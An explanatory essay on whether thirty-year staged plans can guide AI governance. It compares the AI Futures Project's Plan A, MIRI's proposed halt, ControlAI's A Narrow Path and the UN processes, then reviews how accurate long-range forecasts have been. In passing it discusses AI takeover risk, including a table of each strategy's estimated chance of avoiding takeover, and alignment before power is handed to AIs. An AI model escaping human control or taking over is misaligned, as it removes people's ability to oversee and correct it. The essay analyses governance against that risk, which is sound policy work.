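# Can a thirty-year staged plan for global governance guide policy on transformative technology?

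## What is a thirty-year staged plan, and what would make one useful?

A staged plan divides a long period into ordered phases, each with its own aims and milestones. Governments and researchers write them for work that outlasts any one budget or term of office. Countries have used staged plans to reduce arms, cut pollution and merge currencies, and some recent proposals apply the same form to artificial intelligence (AI). Those proposals belong to global governance, which the United Nations Economist Network's *Governance Futures* (2025) defines as "a framework of institutions, rules, norms, and procedures" that helps countries and other actors deal with problems that cross borders.

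AI matters to these planners because it may be a *transformative technology*, meaning one able to change economies, security or politics as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its rapid development makes long-term planning difficult. Anyone writing a thirty-year plan in 2026 has to set out what governments should do in 2045, while experts still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

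A *phase* is one stretch of a staged plan, with a rule for when it begins and ends. A *milestone* is a result, such as a treaty in force, that outsiders can check and that should exist by a given point. "Greater trust between states" would not qualify. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a plan or forecast reaches. Hopkins and Zapata note in *Engaging the Future* (2007) that the horizon is frequently 20 years in urban development, a field with a long literature on what plans are for.

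One reason to plan for thirty years is that treaties are slow. Governments have to negotiate a text, ratify it, fund a body to run it and then find out whether it works, which can take decades. Thirty years also fits within a career. An official who is 28 in 2026 will be 57 in 2055, so one generation can start the work and see it through. There is also a political motive, since the United Nations Economist Network finds many governments unwilling or unable to put the long term ahead of short-term political gains. But in the same policy brief, the Network warns that new technologies, especially AI, are reshaping societies faster than governance systems can adapt. That speed is a reason to expect a thirty-year plan to be wrong.

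### The forecast inside a plan

Hopkins and Zapata distinguish between forecasts, scenarios, visions and plans, terms that people use loosely and that a single document often mixes. A forecast predicts how some variables will change under given conditions. A scenario is a story about how the world might change, and it doesn't have to be likely or welcome. A vision describes a future that people want. A plan sets out intended actions and relates them to other possible actions and to expectations about things the planner cannot control.

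The last part of that definition matters most for technology. Traditional city planners forecast the population, estimate how much land it will need, and then allocate the land and the sewers. If the population grows twice as fast as they expected, the sewers will be too small even if the rest of the plan is flawless.

A dated plan for governing a technology also contains a forecast, usually unwritten, that the technology will not advance faster than the plan's phases allow for. If planners allow until 2035 to build a set of controls, they are assuming that nobody will badly need those controls in 2033, though they may not have noticed the assumption. Sometimes the assumption is explicit. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, but it assumes that superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) would arrive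 in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

Even scenarios go out of date, though their writers do not have to say which future is likely. The British government's science office wrote a set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023, published it in April 2025, and issued a replacement in June 2026. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The office kept its list of critical uncertainties, such as capability, security and adoption, almost unchanged, but rewrote the whole evidence base.

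The new set also covers a very wide range. In its slowest trajectory, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, and in its fastest, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all of them by then. The Government Office for Science doesn't assign a probability to either. This range is for only four years ahead, and the government only wants to use it to stress-test policies. A planner who fixes dates for 2035 or 2045 has to pick a point within a wider range, knowingly or not.

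### Calendar rules and condition rules

The hidden forecast causes harm through the rule that ends a phase. A *calendar rule* starts or ends a phase on a fixed date. A *condition rule* starts or ends a phase when someone establishes a stated fact about the world. The *trigger* is the measured value or event that sets off a condition rule.

A driver who fits winter tyres every year on 1 November is following a calendar rule. Her neighbour, who fits his once the morning temperature has stayed below 7°C for a week, is following a condition rule, with temperature as its trigger. She can book the garage in August, but she will still be on summer tyres if it snows in October. He will do better in a year with unusual weather if he watches the thermometer and the garage has a free slot at short notice. He could also add a *backstop date*, say 1 December, when he changes the tyres even if the temperature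 condition has not been met.

Condition rules are useful to planners who do not control the thing they are waiting for. In *Vain foresight*, an article on why plans go unimplemented, Kaza (2019) gives the example of a town that will require denser housing in a neighbourhood once the main sewer is upgraded. The town writes the housing rules, but a separate water and sewer district owns the pipe, and the upgrade may also depend on a referendum. If the upgrade never happens, the town has still followed its plan, because the plan required denser housing only after the upgrade. Publishing the rule also lets the district know what the town wants and the town's own officials know what to lobby for. Most governments similarly have little influence over the pace of AI, though it would be much harder for them to tell whether their condition had been met than whether a sewer had been upgraded.

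### An example plan

The plan below is an invented example that no government or organisation has proposed. It covers 2026 to 2055 in three phases, and the calendar determines when each one begins and ends.

| Phase | Years | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | 2026–2035 | An incident-reporting treaty by the end of 2028; a system by which major powers verify each other's AI development by the end of 2031; a binding international authority by the end of 2035 |
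| Institution-building | 2036–2045 | None set |
| Long-term settlement | 2046–2055 | None set |

Under the treaty, states would tell each other about serious accidents and near-accidents with AI systems. Verification would go further by requiring each major power to let the others check what it is developing. The authority would be a body whose decisions member states must follow. This order is sensible because reporting requires less of states than inspection does, and without inspections an authority could not tell whether anyone was obeying it.

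Each date also depends on a forecast. The first milestone assumes that no accident before the end of 2028 will be so serious that states would have needed the reporting channel beforehand. The second assumes that the major powers can tolerate not knowing what their rivals are building until the end of 2031. The third assumes that voluntary restraint will hold for almost ten years. The probability that the milestones come too late depends on the pace of AI, but readers can tell from the dates alone what would have to be true for them to come in time.

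### Four jobs a plan can do

A plan can *predict*, *commit*, *coordinate*, and *direct attention to what must start now*. These jobs depend on the forecast to very different degrees.

A plan can also serve as a prediction, because other people read it for clues about the future and adjust to what they find. In *Plans for Urban Development*, Hopkins (2001) says that a town's choice of size for a new sewage plant shapes expectations of fast or slow growth. Planners sometimes choose a forecast because they intend to make it come true, and a city that controls its building permits has some chance of doing so. The example plan gives nobody such control over AI before 2035, so as a prediction it is no better than its guess about the pace of AI.

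A published plan can also commit the people who publish it. Hopkins's *How plans work* (2001) describes the lists of building projects that American cities draw up with their budgets. A citizen who finds a project on the list has some reason to believe the city will build it within a certain time. But Kaza points out that officials routinely ignore the supposedly binding parts of plans, and treats plans as partial commitments, or noisy signals. If a plan set a date of 2028 for a reporting treaty, the date would bind governments roughly to the extent that missing it would embarrass them.

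The best small example of a plan helping governments coordinate comes from a stretch of motorway in Illinois. The city of Champaign and the village of Mahomet lie ten miles apart, and both expected to grow into the land between. If the village zoned its end for industry while the city zoned for housing, neither might get what it intended. A developer could also bargain with both over which would annex the land, and each would lose leverage. Hopkins recounts that the city, the village and the county jointly paid for a plan, and that much of the effort went into agreeing which areas each municipality would eventually annex. An agreed boundary protects both sides whether houses arrive in five years or twenty-five. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because states that fear losing AI companies or military advantage to one another have a similar interest in settling early what each will accept.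 Such an agreement would keep much of its value even if the forecast behind it were off by several years.

Directing attention means working back from a future result to what has to begin today, which planners call backcasting. A sewage plant may take ten years to site, design and build, and then has to serve for another fifty, so *How plans work* treats forecasts of demand sixty years ahead as relevant to a decision about pipes now. Similarly, if negotiators need two years to agree on verification and engineers need three more to build and test the equipment, talks have to open by the end of 2026 to meet the example plan's second milestone. If AI moves faster than the planners assumed, talks should have opened already.

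Backcasting can start from more than one possible future. In July 2026, Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how the group mapped two very different futures for AI and worked backward from both to identify actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

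### The test of usefulness

A thirty-year staged plan is useful if it leads to better decisions over the next few years than a shorter plan or no plan would, even if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

This differs from the obvious test, which is whether events followed the plan. Planning scholars call that test conformance, and many of them no longer apply it to broad, long-range plans. Mastop and Faludi (1997), in *Evaluation of Strategic Plans*, argue that such plans guide the people who make later decisions, so evaluators should ask how a plan performs in those decisions. The two tests can give very different results. According to *Stagnation in housing production*, Dutch policies to contain urban growth conformed well to the national plan but did badly at improving decisions about the stagnation in house-building. Kaza cites a study of the reverse case in Providence, Rhode Island, where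 public and private bodies had produced 20 plans for the city centre since the late 1950s. By the mid-2000s only a few of the proposals had been built, but later plans had picked up ideas from earlier ones, and some of those ideas were gradually built.

It is fair to worry that this lets planners off too lightly, since they can claim that nearly any document "influenced the debate". Kaza, who defends unimplemented plans, also reports a study of hundreds of new firms in which having a business plan made no discernible difference to survival or profit. Firms wrote the plans because funders or governments demanded them, or because other firms in the industry had them. An international plan for AI could easily be written for similar reasons, because summits are expected to produce something.

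The test therefore compares having a plan with having none. That comparison is hard to make, and *How plans work* concedes that for cities it is almost impossible to say what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to say in advance where a plan is likely to help. According to Hopkins, this is when the value of one decision depends on others, the decision cannot be carried out in tiny steps, it is hard to reverse, and foresight is imperfect. A verification system for AI plausibly meets all four conditions. One power's inspections are worth little unless the others admit inspectors, a half-built system may reassure nobody, and a state that has shown its rivals how its AI facilities work cannot take the knowledge back. Because imperfect foresight is one of the conditions that make planning worthwhile, uncertainty about the pace of AI does not by itself defeat the case for a plan.

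Hopkins also requires that the planner's intentions be at least partly predictable, which is harder to achieve over thirty years. There is no sense in fitting today's decision to a later one if nobody knows what people will want by then. A city can be fairly sure that it will still want working sewers in 2055, but the governments of 2055 are much less certain to want the settlement that officials sketched in 2026.

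The comparison with a shorter plan is the harder half of the test. A ten-year plan ending in 2035 would contain every milestone in the example. The following twenty years are useful only if planning for them changes what governments do in the next few years, just as a forecast of a town's eventual size changes the width of the first pipe it lays. For instance, negotiators who expected a permanent authority might write the 2028 treaty so that a later body could take over its staff and records. The second and third phases add nothing if the negotiators would have written the same treaty without them.

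## Which staged plans for governing AI have been proposed, and what do they assume?

Of the best-known proposals for governing AI, *AI 2040: Plan A* comes closest to having a stabilisation phase from 2026 to 2035, but none has one. In this scenario, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want delays of decades and give far fewer dates. The United Nations already runs official processes on AI, but they have no phases. The same five questions apply to all of them: who acts, what the phases are, what ends each phase, how fast the planners expect AI to advance, and what happens if a phase fails.

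### Plan A, year by year

The scenario covers 2027 to 2040 in yearly chapters, and the decisive one is 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts that the American president proposes a joint regime that year and China accepts. The two governments pause all training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, but let companies keep running the models they have. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI, and most of the world has joined the regime, by then a "Consortium".

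Training restarts in 2030 under new rules. Companies must publish nearly all their research methods, which the planners call total research transparency, but they keep the finished models private. Governments also set a ceiling on how capable an AI may be. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US and China would raise this ceiling at the same time and rate.

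In this plan, the best AIs match top human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium stops raising its cap on AI capability. For the next five years, companies run these AIs in guarded data centres and use many of them to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and a cautious advance towards superintelligence begins. People also give AIs control of so many institutions and machines that they could no longer shut all the AIs down.

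Two governments make nearly all the decisions. Alexander describes the other countries as something close to observers, who accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the new wealth. Private companies continue to build the models.

The scheme relies on AI chips being hard to hide. Only a few factories make them, and the biggest data centres use the output of whole power plants. Alexander says inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and thinks the equipment for monitoring data centres will be ready in a year or two. Governments that wanted it for a deal in 2029 would have to start funding it in 2027 or 2028. The Consortium steers progress towards bigger data centres and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

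### Are the dates commitments?

Plan A sets out a pause in 2029, a restart in 2030, a stop in 2035 and a handover in 2040. The AI Futures Project means these dates more loosely than calendar rules, and explains that it chose a timeline because a concrete scenario needs one.

In AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A*, the restart in January 2030 depends on governments being confident that nobody can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. According to a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, this date "isn't loadbearing", and training could stay paused until governments had that confidence. The stop in 2035 also stands for a condition, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) describes as the point where AI is about as capable as people can still control. The handover in 2040 waits until people are very sure that the AIs are aligned.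 Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says that this is "just for narrative flow", and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they then needed that long to be sure superintelligence was safe.

So the later dates illustrate rules that depend on conditions being met. A consultant whom the project paid to criticise its drafts wanted it to delete every date after the deal, since the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can foresee, such as alignment research and what citizens vote for. That was good advice, because with "2040" in the title, many people will take away only that the plan is for humans to hand over power by that year.

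The date of the deal depends on a forecast that AI will take over all the work of AI research in 2030 if governments do nothing. Hamamoto explains that the year came from Thomas Larsen, who led the work and gave roughly even odds that progress would be that fast or faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, expects somewhat faster progress than the scenario shows. On those odds, there is a real chance that an agreement in 2029 would come too late. Governments could delay the handover from 2040 to 2050 and still be following Plan A, but if the forecast is right, they could not delay the deal until 2032.

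They also cannot wait indefinitely once they have a deal. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that treaties end. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. Either side might also use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the planners think would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train such an AI.

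These pressures put a rough upper limit on how long the phases can last, and nothing guarantees that alignment will be ready before then. If it took fifteen years from 2035 instead of five, the treaty would be 21 years old in 2050, and a secret project would have had plenty of time to make progress. Governments would have to choose between handing power to AIs they did not yet trust and relying on an ageing agreement. Alexander's patience about 2100 does not resolve this problem, because it applies only after trusted AIs have taken charge of nuclear weapons and similar levers of power.

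### If there is no deal, or it breaks down

The planners try to ensure that neither China nor the US would gain if their deal collapsed. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before it lost them. The US would do the same with its chips in Mongolia. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

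There may never be a deal in the first place. Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how well several American strategies would turn out if the US tried each one from early 2029. Hamamoto reports his estimates alongside the probabilities that five of the co-authors, including Lifland, gave for each strategy actually happening.

| Strategy | What happens in the US | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
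|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The government agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| Plan B | The government sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra lead for safety work | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+ | The government buys time with domestic regulation and export controls | 45% | 8–25% |
| Plan C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| Plan D | Companies race at close to full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

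Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. These are one team's ratings of its own proposal. More importantly, the team doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, and thinks the strategy with the worst outcome is the most likely. Plan A's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how much it helps if nobody signs the deal. Parts of it could still help. Equipment for checking what a data centre is doing, for instance, would be useful to the negotiators of almost any later agreement.

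### Would governments agree to it?

Plan A needs an American government that makes good decisions for more than ten years. Alexander acknowledges that it assumes a wise US for the sake of the story, but requires China and everyone else to behave believably. Critics have doubted its assumptions about both the US and China.

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks the case for Chinese agreement to Plan A comes down to a claim that the plan would fix everything. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China is doing badly out of the present situation, and that its leaders will see this more clearly as AI grows more powerful and the US stays ahead. That gives China a decent reason to want a slowdown while it is behind, but a weaker reason to accept Plan A's version, in which the public can watch what Chinese regulators do.

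A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most US politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a president who did come to believe in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. The AI Futures Project admits that it knows much more about AI than about its politics. It has asked others to study how the Chinese Communist Party would respond and whether some variant of the plan would be easier to get adopted. The project therefore knows least about what would happen in 2029, the year on which every later phase depends.

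From the early 2030s, the Consortium countries would limit growth in chip and robot production to fourfold a year. The post *Plan A by AI 2040* calls these limits the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

The paid consultant worried instead that Plan A begins with foreign policy. Leaders in both countries may come to fear AI's effect on their own hold on power more than they fear each other. In that case, a treaty would last better if it grew out of laws that each country had already passed for its own reasons. Plan A includes a "domestic-first" version in its list of rival plans worth working out, and Hamamoto notes that the same team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026.

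Krier also dislikes big plans drawn up in advance. He argues that governments normally write strategies that keep their options open, and that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan would allow ten more years of trial and error. This reply is persuasive on pace, since regulators could extend any of the pauses. It is weaker on transparency, because once companies have published their algorithms, nobody can make them secret again. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argues that when good arguments exist for both openness and secrecy, governments should prefer plans that they can amend later. In the discussion below the response to Krier, a Plan A author has since said that the plan does not depend on total transparency and could work with a laxer rule.

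### Could the pause end in a faster race?

Under Plan A, companies build huge numbers of chips but are barred from using them for the research that leads most directly to superintelligence. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". If the rules broke down, their owners could quickly switch them to that research.

The scenario's figures suggest how much computing power would be available if the race restarted. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. According to Hamamoto, 2,800 of these units make up 0.001 per cent of the world's total when inspections begin in 2029, which puts the total at about 280 million. By 2034 it is 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing power available for research would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about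 six times slower. If the relationship also holds for increases, a race that restarted in 2034 would be many times faster than the one the deal had stopped.

The plan relies heavily on mutually assured compute destruction, in which chips are destroyed if the treaty collapses. According to the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), Larsen thinks that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger, verification is reliable, and the chips can be reliably destroyed. The last condition looks the least certain, because a government whose treaty has just collapsed would have to destroy some of the most valuable equipment it owns, within days or hours, on the territory of a third country.

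Plan A invites others to work out the details of a variant that would avoid most of the problem by limiting the supply of chips and focusing less on algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that heavy restrictions on chips could often provide a delay of 15 to 30 years by themselves, which is longer than Plan A's delay and would leave less hardware idle.

Krier expects the deal to turn a race between companies into a more dangerous race between states. The authors reply that the states would by then have the means to slow down together, but that would hold only while both stayed in the deal.

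### What if AI progress stalls?

One of the few complaints in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is that the scenario offers little on slow progress. Alexander addresses this possibility in one sentence on Astral Codex Ten, writing that if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything and Plan A hardly matters either way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, however, judges in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that the plan would survive "much less dramatic" economic effects in the medium term.

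The effect of a stall in AI progress would depend largely on when it came. A stall before 2029 would probably prevent a deal, because in the scenario Washington accepts that it has lost control only after a series of alarming advances. If the stall came after 2029, the ceiling on capability would have little effect, because no AI would reach it. But inspectors would still be visiting data centres and companies would still be giving away their research, for less and less benefit. After ten years of little progress, governments might let the treaty lapse, and progress might then pick up again. Plan A's condition rules can adjust the phases when progress is slow, but they can't keep governments interested in the treaty.

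The consultant expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, a path between a stall and an explosion. In 10 to 20 years, control over AI would matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now. On that view, a treaty in 2029 would be early, and each country would have time to pass its own laws first.

### Plans for longer delays

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* treats an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious rival to Plan A. Under Plan S, governments would stop all progress in the most advanced AI for at least a few years and resume when some condition held, such as better alignment methods or reliable lie detectors. The paper favors Plan A mainly on the grounds that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. By that reasoning, someone who trusted a treaty to sustain the halt, or who doubted that expert-level AIs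 would be safe to use, should choose Plan S.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement for a halt of this kind in November 2025. The US and China would lead a coalition whose members would limit the size of training runs, track chips to verify compliance, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. They would introduce these controls in stages. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Members could also act against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

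The team acknowledges that its plan has drawbacks. Everyone would give up some useful AI, the US would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might use the controls for authoritarian ends. The team considers these drawbacks preferable to an AI race.

MIRI's proposal requires less forecasting than Plan A at the start, because governments would begin as soon as they could agree. The pace of technology matters more later. The team believed its controls would be sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make the controls less effective. A limit on the size of training runs stops working once developers can train a dangerous system with a run below the limit. Over several decades the coalition would probably have to keep lowering the limit, and its members would have to agree on the size of each reduction.

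ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, published a three-phase plan called *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In the first phase, Safety, governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years through licences and bans, including a ban on AIs that rapidly improve other AIs. In the second, Stability, they build international institutions. In the third, Flourishing, researchers develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control.

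In outline, this is the real proposal closest to the invented example plan, which also starts with a long protective phase and then builds institutions. But the order is less strict than it looks. The institutions are there to stop rivalry between states from undoing the national bans, so governments could hardly wait 20 years to build them. The 20-year figure also raises the question of what governments should do if the science isn't ready by then, which MIRI's open-ended halt avoids.

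### The United Nations

The official processes are much more modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two, neither of which can bind a state: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report every year on what researchers know about AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

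The advantage of this arrangement over a staged plan is that the experts can take account of AI's latest capabilities each year, so they don't have to guess in 2026 what governments will need in 2035. But without milestones, nobody can show that the process has fallen behind, even if governments hold a Dialogue every summer until 2055 without agreeing on anything.

The panel could still be useful to people with more ambitious plans. Condition rules need somebody to establish the facts, and rival governments are more likely to accept the findings of a UN panel than those of each other's agencies. To do this, the panel would need much more access than it has, since its experts have no power to inspect a company or a data centre.

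Side by side, the proposals differ most in what brings a phase to an end.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement | *A Narrow Path* | UN processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US and China, then most other states; companies build the models | A coalition led by the US and China | National governments, then international institutions | UN member states and 40 experts |
| Phases | Training pause (2029); rising ceiling on capability (2030–2035); pause at expert level (2035–2040); superintelligence (from 2040) | Staged introduction of controls, then a halt of potentially decades | Safety (20 years); Stability; Flourishing | None; yearly reports and meetings |
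| What ends a phase | Conditions on security, capability and alignment; the dates after the deal are illustrations | Safe development becomes possible | 20 years for Safety; no dates for the rest | Nothing |
| Assumed pace | Without a deal, AI automates all AI research in 2030 | Danger close enough to justify a halt now | Superintelligence possible within 20 years unless governments prevent it | None |
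| If a phase fails | Pauses can lengthen; if the deal collapses, each side destroys its chips | Members act against the offending state | Without Stability, rivalry may undo the national bans | Talks continue the next year |

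## How accurate have forecasts twenty to thirty years ahead been?

A plan with milestones for 2045 or 2055 needs forecasts that reach two or three decades ahead, and very few studies have checked forecasts that old. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of perhaps two earlier studies with data on horizons above 25 years. They added one of their own, and some political forecasts from the 1990s have since reached their target dates. One team found 14 per cent of long-term technology forecasts successful, while Kott and Perconti gave the forecasts they assessed an average score of 76 per cent. Much of that gap probably comes from what each team counted as a success.

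### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities about world politics in the 1980s. Most of the forecasts in his first large set of results, published in 2005, looked no more than five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On economic indicators, changes of leader and shifts in policy, they also struggled to beat a simple rule that things would happen about as often as before. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had declined towards chance five years out, and people sometimes cite this against long-range forecasting in general. Muehlhauser looked up the figures for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found the decline smaller than he had assumed from that description.

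Tetlock had also asked small groups a few questions that would take 25 years to settle. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores their answers from 1988 and 1997. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were experts on the subject, and the others were highly educated generalists.

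The team used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules. One always predicted no change. The other gave every case a probability of change equal to the actual frequency of change over the period. The second rule was hard to beat because it used a frequency nobody could have known at the time.

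| Average Brier score | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

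On nuclear weapons, the experts' error at 25 years was half that of the better rule. They gave the countries that went nuclear in that time an average chance of 72 per cent, and those that did not 9 per cent. The generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, expertise made no difference to accuracy. Both groups were more accurate than the rules, but only slightly at 25 years, and the experts had given the changes that happened an average chance of only 37 per cent.

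Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the subjects. The engineering needed for a bomb follows from well-understood principles, but nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a border will move. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them. The forecaster made exceptions for India and Pakistan, which seemed about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and for North Korea, which seemed 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

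This is the best available evidence of skill at 25 years, but there isn't much of it. Only those three countries changed status, so the experts' lead depends on three events. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also says that most of the questions were probably easier than questions about faster-moving subjects, though it suggests that the forecasters may have been unusually gifted as well.

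The scores also reflect only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave on average a 5 per cent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had occurred in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the generalists. An expert who underestimates the risk of a rare disaster will look skilful in almost every period without one.

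Averages of many people's forecasts were more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A government that needs a long-range estimate should therefore average the forecasts of many people, and on a subject like borders they need not be specialists.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. That was 33 years ahead, about as long as the whole example plan. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge how the list had turned out.

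According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts independently rated each of the hundred forecasts on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) down to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay" (a good prediction that had come true). About 45 of the hundred met that standard.

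The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and inexpensive missile defence.

A score of 45 per cent might be respectable for such a bold list, but Kahn and Wiener were much more confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, which would make them hugely overconfident. He allows that they may have meant only that each of those innovations had a good chance, but even then they were overconfident.

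About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright argues that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. The economist John Kay points out that projecting the pace of progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated later advances in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated those in electronics.

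The advice to follow steady trends works well if the forecaster picks the right one. In 1967 aircraft had also been getting faster for decades, but that trend did not last. The forecasting record in computing is a reason to take AI's several steep trends seriously, but it comes from a field whose trend happened to continue.

### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. The average score was 0.76.

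Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate. The 38 statements on sensors, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

These marks are for a fairly undemanding kind of forecast. A technology counted as available if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Armies did not need to have bought it or changed how they fought because of it. If a source described something as possible provided research went well, Kott and Perconti turned this into a plain statement that it would exist by 2020. They also left out statements too vague to judge. These choices suit a study of technical progress, but a government that wants to know what its rivals will be using needs a forecast that is harder to make.

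A planner also can't tell from an average across five sources how well she would have done by following one of them. The list contains opposite predictions about electromagnetic guns. The thriller has one firing from an aircraft, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon expected none on ground or air platforms, so a planner reading both in 1999 would have had to choose between them.

Kott and Perconti scored only what the forecasters had predicted, so they also left out important technologies that no forecaster on the list had foreseen, which they regard as a more profound limitation. They consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, since an enemy may have the weapon that one's own forecasters overlooked.

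### The existence of a technology and its date

The figure of 14 per cent comes from a study that used a stricter test. As Kott and Perconti describe it, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) took forecasts that named a year and counted one as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length either side of that year. An event forecast in 1990 for 2020, for example, had to happen between 2011 and 2029. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed, as did 14 per cent of those for 11 years or more ahead. The researchers excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14 per cent figure is not a success rate for thirty-year forecasts.

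A technology that appeared in 2005 would pass Kott and Perconti's test for 2020 but fail the stricter test because it came early. The two samples also differ in other ways, and some of the failed forecasts were of things that never happened. Still, anyone who schedules a treaty conference or sets a budget for a particular year relies on predicted dates, which have the worse record.

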